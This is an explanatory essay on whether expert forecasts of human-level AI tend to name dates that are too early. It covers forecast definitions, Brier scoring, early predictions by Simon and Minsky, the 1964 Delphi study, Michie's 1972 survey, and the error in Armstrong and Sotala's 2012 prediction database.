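# Are forecasts of AI biased toward early dates, and can expert forecasts be relied on?

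## What an AI timeline forecast is and how it can be checked

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, given as either a date or probabilities over dates. Computer scientists have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and critics have long complained that the dates are too early, meaning that the predicted year passes without the event happening. A forecast is too late if the event happens before the predicted date.

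Current forecasts differ by decades. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) contrasts two of them. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a 50% chance that remote work will be fully automated by 2045.

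A complete forecast consists of an event, a date, and the probability that the event will have happened by that date. People often leave out the probability. AI Impacts (2015), in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, noted that one person may "predict" the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, while another predicts the year by which it is almost certain. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore name years decades apart. In the group's survey of machine learning researchers, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of outdoing people at every task within 15 years, 50% within 40 years and 90% within 100. A newspaper could use any of those three periods to report when experts expect this to happen.

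Individual forecasters also spread their probabilities over many years. Ord reproduces the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median, the year by which he thinks the chance reaches one half, is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The most likely year comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates, since the event cannot happen in the past but could be a century away. Ord remarks that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

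### The targets: AGI, HLMI and FAOL

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. One, from OpenAI's charter, requires systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter one requires AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another scores AI against a well-educated adult in ten mental domains, and by this measure OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

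Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when an ability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. On the loosest definitions, AGI may already exist. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued for counting existing systems as AGI. He sets a higher bar but grants that this is debatable.

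Surveys of AI researchers use terms with fixed wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing once machines, with no human help, can do every task both better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both terms, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

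HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same target if read literally, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the combined forecast of the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that some respondents may have thought FAOL required employers to adopt the machines. In a text that language models drafted and people checked, Sarma and colleagues also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording rules this out.

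The abbreviation HLMI also has more than one definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier to meet than the earlier definition because it doesn't require machines to do every task and has no condition about cost, so a forecast date for one shouldn't be read as a date for the other. Even when the definition stays the same, answers change with the wording of the question.

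### Bias, noise and overconfidence

A set of forecasts can go wrong through bias (errors in the same direction), noise (errors that scatter) or overconfidence (ranges that are too narrow). For example, suppose that in 2020 five people forecast when a robot will first be able to repair any household appliance. Each names a year and is 80% sure that the correct year is within one year of it.

| Forecast | 80% range | If the robot arrives in 2030 | If the robot arrives in 2040 |
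|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2025–2027 | 4 years too early | 14 years too early |
| 2028 | 2027–2029 | 2 years too early | 12 years too early |
| 2030 | 2029–2031 | exact | 10 years too early |
| 2032 | 2031–2033 | 2 years too late | 8 years too early |
| 2034 | 2033–2035 | 4 years too late | 6 years too early |
| Average error | | 0 | 10 years too early |

If the robot arrives in 2030, the forecasts miss by 2.4 years on average, but the early and late errors cancel, so the group has noise but no bias. If it arrives in 2040, the forecasts are just as scattered, but the group is biased because all of them are too early, by ten years on average.

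Forecasters are overconfident when their ranges are too narrow. An 80% range should contain the true date about four times in five. Here only one of the five ranges contains 2030, so the group is overconfident even in the case where it has no bias. If each forecaster had given a range of four years either side of the same middle date, every range would have contained 2030, and the noise would have been unchanged.

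The forecasts are identical in both cases. A reader in 2020 could tell from the disagreement among the five that most had to be wrong, but not whether they were too early or too late. AI Impacts similarly notes that real predictions of human-level AI differ by about a century, so many must be far off, though the distribution as a whole may still be informative.

Forecasters who read the same news and share the same assumptions will all miss in the same direction when one event surprises them, so five such misses are not five separate pieces of evidence. Showing that forecasters habitually name dates that are too early requires many events.

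### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people predict which days will be rainy.

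The usual remedy is a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised at the US Weather Bureau. For a question with a yes or no answer, one takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability, o the outcome and N the number of questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first event happens.

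- 80%, happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 30%, did not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- 60%, did not happen: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The sum is 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.16. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the forecaster had said 100% for the third event, that answer alone would have contributed 1 to the sum, and the score would have risen to about 0.38.

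*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the standard reference points for the Brier score: 0 is perfect accuracy, 1 is the worst possible score, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Some authors use a scale twice as large. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses the same range, so an uninformed guess on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

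Beating 0.25 is easy when the events are rare. In Brier's example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the shorter scale without knowing which occasions would be wet. If one milestone in ten comes true, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09. A score of 0 is usually out of reach, even for a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, because an event with a true chance of 60% will sometimes fail to happen. In simulations reported in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025), such a forecaster scored 0.167 on average when the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

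A forecaster's Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that people who can choose their questions can improve their scores by choosing easy ones, so it compares each forecaster with others who answered the same question. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore little help in judging who forecasts better.

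A good score can also hide poor calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a forecaster who is good at separating events that happen from those that do not can score well and still be overconfident. Foster and Hart explain this by writing the Brier score as the sum of two parts. One measures how well the forecaster sorts events into groups that turn out alike, and the other measures calibration. For example, someone who gives a 75% chance of rain before every wet day and 25% before every dry one sorts the days perfectly but is underconfident. Their score is 0.0625, all of it from calibration error.

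A timeline can be scored in this way once someone divides it into yes-or-no questions. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If that year ends without HLMI, the 10% forecast will score 0.01, and if HLMI arrives in time, it will score 0.81. A score of 0.01 would not show that 10% was right, since forecasts of 2% or 15% would also score close to zero. The survey's 50% chance by 2047 can't be scored until HLMI arrives or 2047 ends.

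### Why the early failures come first

Human-level AI has not arrived on any demanding definition. Sarma and colleagues conclude that AGI forecasts offer no resolved questions (those with a known outcome) on which to check anyone's calibration. Some of the forecast dates have passed, but they are not a fair sample. A forecast can be shown to be too early once the year it names ends without the event, but it can't be shown to be too late until the event happens. Until then, every failed forecast on record will be one that was too early, whether or not forecasters tend to name dates that are too early.

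In the robot example, an observer at the end of 2029 sees that two forecasts, 2026 and 2028, were too early and that three are still open. The observer would see the same thing whether the robot is a year away and the group has no bias, or the robot is eleven years away and all five forecasts are too early. By the end of 2035 the observer can tell these cases apart, because either the robot has existed for five years, or all five forecasts have failed and the case for bias is much stronger.

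The relevant measure is the share of forecasts made at a given time that have failed, out of a total that includes forecasts with distant dates and those that said "never". A long list of failures is not enough to calculate that share.

Publication bias distorts the record of forecasts because some forecasts are more likely than others to be stated and recorded. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, gives several reasons why this bias favours early dates. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a collector of predictions will record only theirs. Even an explicit denial can be left out. One collection counted Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction, but not Mitch Kapor's bet against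 it.

If a forecaster names a year and it passes without the predicted AI, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Kokotajlo, for example, gives a 73% probability that 2028 will end without an AI that equals top human experts.

Evidence on bias therefore has to come from elsewhere. One source is old predictions whose dates passed long ago, provided the record also includes people who expected a long wait. Another is forecasts of nearer milestones. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and many of those forecasts come due within a few years. However, skill at these forecasts may not carry over to longer-range ones. Sarma and colleagues caution that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on distant, vague ones.

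Comparing groups of forecasters can reveal errors before the outcome is known. If people who volunteer a date name earlier years than people who answer a survey about the same event, at least one group is wrong, though the comparison can't show which. AI Impacts roughly estimated this difference at less than a decade, and guessed that selection bias has an effect of around two decades. Selection bias arises here because people who make forecasts differ from those who don't. For instance, people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it.

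Experts in other fields have a longer record of forecasts. They predict chemical reactions and astronomical events well and many other things poorly. AI Impacts judged that AI shares several features with the subjects people predict badly, but said it had not looked into that evidence in depth.

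## The predictions of the 1950s to the 1970s

Critics who say that AI forecasts give dates that are too early usually cite the field's founders first, especially Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky. These researchers made confident predictions, and most of the dates they gave passed without the predicted machines being built. Larger groups and more cautious scientists also made forecasts in those years, but people quote them much less often.

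### What the founders predicted

In 1955 John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which gave the field its name, set no date for human-level AI. It listed problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that McCarthy said fifty years after the workshop that it had fallen short of his expectations, mainly because AI was harder than the organisers had thought.

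Predictions with definite dates came two years after the proposal. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon presented the paper at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was the end of 1967.

- **A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.** IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years after the deadline. According to AGIRecord, an anonymous online list of AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 still played well below master level.
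- **A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.** In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Since a person had proposed the conjecture, even this met only half of the prediction.
- **A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.** Some listeners admired computer compositions in the 1980s and 1990s, but the prediction has no clear test, so it is hard to date.
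- **Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.** This has not happened.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often give its year as 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, so Simon was clearly not predicting it for 1980. But his claim about what machines would be technically able to do made no exception for these jobs. The machines of 1980 could not do most human work at any price, so the forecast was still far too early.

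Minsky began cautiously, saying in 1961, at age 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before this happened. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would lie beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that forecast failed in 1997. Even if machines now cover most areas of intellect, as one could argue, the forecast was about thirty years too early.

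An even earlier date attributed to Minsky may not be his. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelt the name of the robot he was writing about and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

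Muehlhauser, who collected these objections, is also cautious about Minsky's own account. Minsky recalled in the 1990s that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as evidence.

The mathematician I. J. Good made equally bold but less well-known predictions. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine that far surpassed human intellect to 1994, give or take ten years.

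### The 1964 Delphi study

Researchers at RAND ran a broader exercise in 1963 and 1964, described in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). They asked experts about the next fifty years using the Delphi method, in which experts respond to one another's views through questionnaires instead of in a meeting, where a famous or persuasive speaker might sway the group. The researchers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those who answered, 42 were RAND staff or consultants.

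Six panels, one of them on automation, each answered four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart. In the first round, panel members suggested possible developments. In the second, they divided their probability for each development among several periods, and the researchers used these answers to calculate the year when the chance reached 50%. In the later rounds, members saw a summary of the group's answers, gave reasons if they disagreed, and could revise their dates. Panels returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round, so each date is based on a small group's answers.

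These are four of the automation panel's final forecasts:

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making at management level in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
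| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 |

The IQ question comes closest to a timeline for general machine intelligence. Gordon and Helmer required the machine to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Machines that could take such a test as printed appeared only in the 2020s. The median answer was therefore at least thirty years too early, and at least three-quarters of the answers were at least twenty years too early.

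The Delphi procedure seems to have made this forecast worse. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, the panel narrowed this to 1984–2000, which excluded the decade when such machines appeared. Across all the questions the researchers repeated, the final range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the first. Experts who see each other's answers may converge without becoming more accurate.

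The experts also seem to have been overconfident. Three panels, including the one on automation, gave the years by which they were 50% and 90% confident that each event would happen. The 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. If the IQ forecast followed this pattern, the panel would have been 90% confident that such a machine would exist by about 2011.

Not all of the panel's dates were too early. Its list is in order of median date, which places automated searches for legal information between 1974 and 1979. Lexis, a commercial service of this kind, opened in 1973. The same list places widespread robot services, including household robots, between 1979 and 1990. The panel's forecasts were much better for searching stored text than for work that required a machine to understand new questions or move around a house.

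Many of the other forecasts are hard to score. For instance, it is unclear how much automatic decision-making would count as "widespread". Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual change. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found the same problem in other old forecasting exercises and concluded that it is hard to learn much about accuracy from them.

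### Michie's survey of researchers

The earliest known survey of researchers about human-level AI dates from 1972. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and Michie (1973) reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The survey does not seem to have asked how confident people were. Michie gave few details of the method, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it is unclear whether he ran the survey himself.

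This survey includes people who expected a long wait, so it shows what share of the forecasts failed. The first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second group's in 2022. On a demanding definition of human-level AI, nearly three-fifths of the respondents were therefore too early, and the rest may still be right. The median answer was the option ending in 2022, so if the AI systems of the mid-2020s count as human-level, the median respondent was only a few years off.

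These answers are much less extreme than the founders' predictions. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* compares them with recent surveys and finds that researchers in 1972 did not expect a much shorter wait for human-level AI than researchers do now. Its author, Katja Grace, adds that the poll seems to have offered only about five options, so some people who expected it in 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

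The survey can't show what most researchers believed in 1960, because by 1972 the field had had several disappointments and some respondents may have dropped earlier and bolder expectations.

### The sceptics' record

Some leading scientists were cautious from the start. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple, describable job. The neural networks that now do both tasks largely fit this description, although they run on ordinary digital hardware. Shannon also warned that predictions about technology are often too conservative, because people extend trends in a straight line when progress is exponential.

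The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He argued that the programs of the time, which followed explicit rules, would not lead to general intelligence because people rely on abilities that such rules do not capture. Muehlhauser judged the report's criticisms to be largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected the report to be weak. He added that AI researchers hardly responded to it and often misrepresented it when they did.

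Dreyfus's broader statements have fared worse. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but digital computers can now recognise images and converse. Muehlhauser thinks the context shows that Dreyfus meant computers programmed with the methods of the time. On this reading he was mostly right, but his claim covered only one approach to AI and is little help in predicting when another might succeed.

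In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate because translation requires intuition, which he said they cannot have. Machine translation is now routine, so he was wrong. In 1966 a US advisory committee made the more modest claim that machine translation of general scientific text was not in immediate prospect, which was correct.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government's science funding body. He concluded that the field had not produced the major results its supporters had promised, and that methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of combinations grew too fast. Many AI researchers came to agree. Muehlhauser cites several histories reporting that researchers in the 1970s realised their early schedules had been far too short.

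The British government used Lighthill's report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job, became commercially useful in the early 1980s, and the government restored the funding. By 1986 one such program was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders.

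The sceptics were generally right that human-level AI would not come soon. But they also said that computers would never do certain things, which is the latest possible forecast, and several of these forecasts have failed. Neither Dreyfus nor Lighthill is known for naming a year for human-level AI, so their accuracy can't be compared directly with Simon's or Minsky's.

### What the early forecasts teach

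Muehlhauser tested the common argument that today's AI forecasts are probably too early because AI has gone through repeated waves of hype. He found only one wave that was mainly about human-level AI, from about 1956 to 1973. The second, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn that expectations were too high. The collection of published predictions he examined includes only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three were extrapolations of computing power. If he is right, forecasts of human-level AI have failed on a large scale only once, which is weak evidence for a recurring pattern.

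He also asked whether a careful outsider could have seen through the early predictions. He guesses that he might have believed them after less than 15 hours of study, especially if he had mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Shannon. He says he can't be sure, because he knows how the next fifty years turned out. Better evidence comes from a 1961 panel discussion in which McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who was not a computer specialist. Pierce was not persuaded, and asked whether he would live long enough to see Minsky's predictions come true.

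The strength of the case also depends on which predictions people remember. People are more likely to repeat a confident date that failed than a forecast that something will take a very long time. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications don't discuss the speed of progress, and suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. AI Impacts makes a similar point. Michie's survey has 63 respondents, while a well-known database of predictions contains only 11 others from before 1980. If those 11 predict much earlier dates than the survey respondents did, they are the exceptions.

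Selective memory can explain why the famous predictions are so extreme, but the bias toward early dates also appears in groups that nobody selected for being wrong. Most of the dates that the Delphi panel gave for machine intelligence were too early, and so were most of those from Michie's respondents.

But these forecasts were not independent, so many failed together when a shared assumption turned out to be wrong. The AI pioneers knew one another's views, and Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his. Many of them also believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Half of the Delphi respondents had ties to RAND, where Newell had worked.

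The early record is good evidence that AI's founders expected human-level machines too soon, and moderate evidence that other experts of their time did too. It is weak evidence that forecasters in general have this bias, because it covers only one generation, which underestimated the problem in much the same way.

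## The database of 95 predictions, its error and what it still shows

The best-known attempt to test published AI forecasts for bias is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which studied 95 dated predictions made since 1950. It drew three main conclusions: forecasters most often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, experts' forecasts resembled everyone else's, and, contrary to a popular theory, forecasters did not tend to expect AI just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala withdrew the conclusion about experts in 2016 because it came from a misread spreadsheet column. The other two still stand, although the clustering of forecasts 15 to 25 years ahead is much weaker evidence of bias than it first appears.

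### How the predictions became dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected the predictions for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 statements about the future of AI in the literature, including even arguments that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Of these, 95 gave some timeline for human-level AI. The collection was far from complete. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a 2018 count of around 1,300 public predictions, including surveys.

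Very few of the 95 forecasters named a year and gave it a 50% probability, so Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each statement to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and, when a source reported several experts' views, the median expert's date. He left dates for partial AI and for AI far beyond human ability unchanged, because there were few of each and in about equal numbers. For a phrase such as "within thirty years", he judged from the surrounding text whether it meant a range or an end date. In his first account of the results, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong called some of these choices "somewhat arbitrary" and expected that they had introduced biases.

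A person who expects AI "within about 100 years" and one who expects it "in about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but Armstrong's midpoint rule can put their forecasts fifty years apart. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later edition of the same data, records the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. This rule can instead produce dates that are too late, since someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a forecast of 3000. The median forecast was 2030 under Armstrong's rule and 2037 under AI Impacts' rule.

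AI Impacts also cut the number of predictions from 95 to 65. It removed duplicates, summaries of surveys that the original had counted as single forecasts, repeated forecasts by one person within ten years, and statements that weren't about general AI. It added a few predictions that the collectors had missed. Some of the discarded entries came from a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The database recorded each "within 70 years" answer as a forecast of 70 years and left out the other answers, which accidentally created a pattern that mostly reflected the number in the question.

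The predictions in the cleaned data are still about different events. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that some people used "human-level AI" for a nearly perfect replica of a person and others for software that could undercut a human worker without resembling one. Some required consciousness, and some set no limit on cost. Part of the spread in the dates therefore comes from differences in definition.

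The forecasters also lacked variety. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) traces about 70% of the individual forecasts to three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A few dozen forecasts from such groups can't represent the opinion of a whole field.

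### Do people predict AI just before they die?

Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the author Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a wonderful future technology will arrive at the latest date they could still live to see it, supposedly because they hope to escape death.

The original evidence concerned a different technology, the transfer of human minds into computers. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes looked up people who had publicly predicted this and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched for every person. Kelly heard this story from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

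Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, nine or ten dates would have fallen within that range. An earlier count by Sotala found 6 out of 37.

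AI Impacts reached the same result by a different method. If the law held, older people would expect a shorter wait because they have fewer years left, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. In the cleaned data the correlation is −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts suggests the law might still hold for mind transfer, which could directly save someone from dying, whereas human-level AI would not obviously do so. The result is evidence against one form of wishful thinking, but people could still have other reasons to favour early dates.

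### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported forecasts from 62 experts and 33 non-experts. Of the experts, 21 (34%) predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, as did 13 (39%) of the non-experts, and the full charts for the two groups were almost identical. They concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the forecasts. This fitted their theoretical argument that experts do well when they get quick feedback, which people who forecast human-level AI never get.

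Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the published spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts. It had eight columns for the method behind each prediction, such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority" (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). The "expert authority" label was on 62 predictions and missing from the other 33, the same numbers as in the supposed groups of experts and non-experts.

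The label appears to have meant that an expert had offered an opinion without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. A journalist who quoted researchers would get it, even if an AI researcher who argued from a trend in computing power would not. Marcus Hutter, a leading theorist of general AI, was therefore classed as a "non-expert", while Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article attributed to Minsky a quotation he disputed, counted as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another, which is partly why the groups looked alike.

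The people who appeared more than once made up only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace saw about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group. Even so, she thought the sorting was too haphazard to reveal much about experts. The comparison does show that forecasts with and without stated reasons had similar dates. This didn't surprise her, since Kurzweil gives much the same date whether or not he mentions computer hardware that day.

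Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) wrote that he had coded the data in one way, and that a misunderstanding about what it meant then led to a false conclusion in the paper. He was embarrassed by the mistake but glad they had published the data, because that was how Grace found it. By then the claim had spread. Grace herself had listed it in 2015 among common complaints about AI forecasts, though she thought it a weak one, and Muehlhauser had quoted her list. Grace and Muehlhauser both edited their articles in the summer of 2016.

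Sotala still maintained that experts are poor at forecasting AI, for three other reasons: their predicted dates vary widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop expertise at tasks of this kind. These are reasons to distrust any single forecast, but they don't show that forecasts are biased toward early dates.

Armstrong then compared the groups properly, using AI Impacts' division of the forecasters by occupation. This division separated AGI researchers, who work specifically on general intelligence, from other AI researchers.

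| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

On these figures, a forecaster's occupation seems to matter a great deal. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, and people with no special connection to the subject were the most likely to expect a very long wait. The original paper had reported no visible difference between experts and non-experts.

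But the groups are tiny, and Armstrong himself called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, close to AI Impacts' own count. If those sizes are right, the 54% is seven AGI researchers and the 13% is one person. If AGI researchers and other AI researchers were equally likely to choose 10 to 25 years, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

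### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala considered a common explanation for the cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead, which is that researchers who predict AI in that time get credit for working on something that will soon matter, but will have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. They also found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and these had put AI a similar number of years away. Armstrong thought it extremely unlikely that well-informed modern experts would arrive at the same spread of predictions as their mistaken predecessors.

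Yet a forecaster with no bias can also say "twenty years" for decades. Suppose someone believes that human-level AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in each year, if it has not arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after n years is 0.966 multiplied by itself n times:

- after 10 years: 0.966¹⁰ ≈ 0.71
- after 20 years: 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50
- after 40 years: 0.966⁴⁰ ≈ 0.25
- after 60 years: 0.966⁶⁰ ≈ 0.13

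The median wait is therefore 20 years, so in 1950 this person predicts 1970. If AI has not arrived by 1960, the chance for each later year is still 3.4%, and the median moves to 1980. If it has not arrived by 2010, the median moves to 2030. These forecasts all follow correctly from the same belief, so a receding date does not prove bias. The belief may even be true, since AI would still fail to arrive for sixty years about one time in eight.

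Sixty years without AI is still some evidence that the yearly chance was set too high. Suppose a second person is unsure whether that chance is 3.4% or 1%, and starts by thinking the two equally likely. The probability of sixty years without AI is about 13% under the higher figure and 55% under the lower one, so after those years this person should give the 1% figure a probability of about 81%. At 1% a year the median wait is 69 years, so the forecast should now be much longer than twenty years. Someone who still says "twenty years" needs a reason to think the chance has risen, such as visible progress in the field.

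The calculation also doesn't explain why so many people settle on about twenty years rather than ten or forty. Muehlhauser suspects this is partly a default for people who have no idea how long a technology will take. Ten years may feel like the soonest reasonable answer, while more than fifty may feel overconfident unless they have a particular obstacle in mind. Judging by eye from a chart of the forecasts, he thought the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year, while staying ten to fifty years away. He suggested checking whether old forecasts of space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers behaved the same way.

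The cluster is also less striking in the cleaned data. In the original, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead. In Armstrong's later table, the share is also 36% overall, but for the wider range of 10 to 25 years. The comparison isn't exact, because the later table uses AI Impacts' reading of the statements, which tends to give later dates.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a forecast and the length of the predicted wait. This similarity between old and new forecasts also has a simple explanation, since most were made within about twenty years of one another. However, all six forecasts from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

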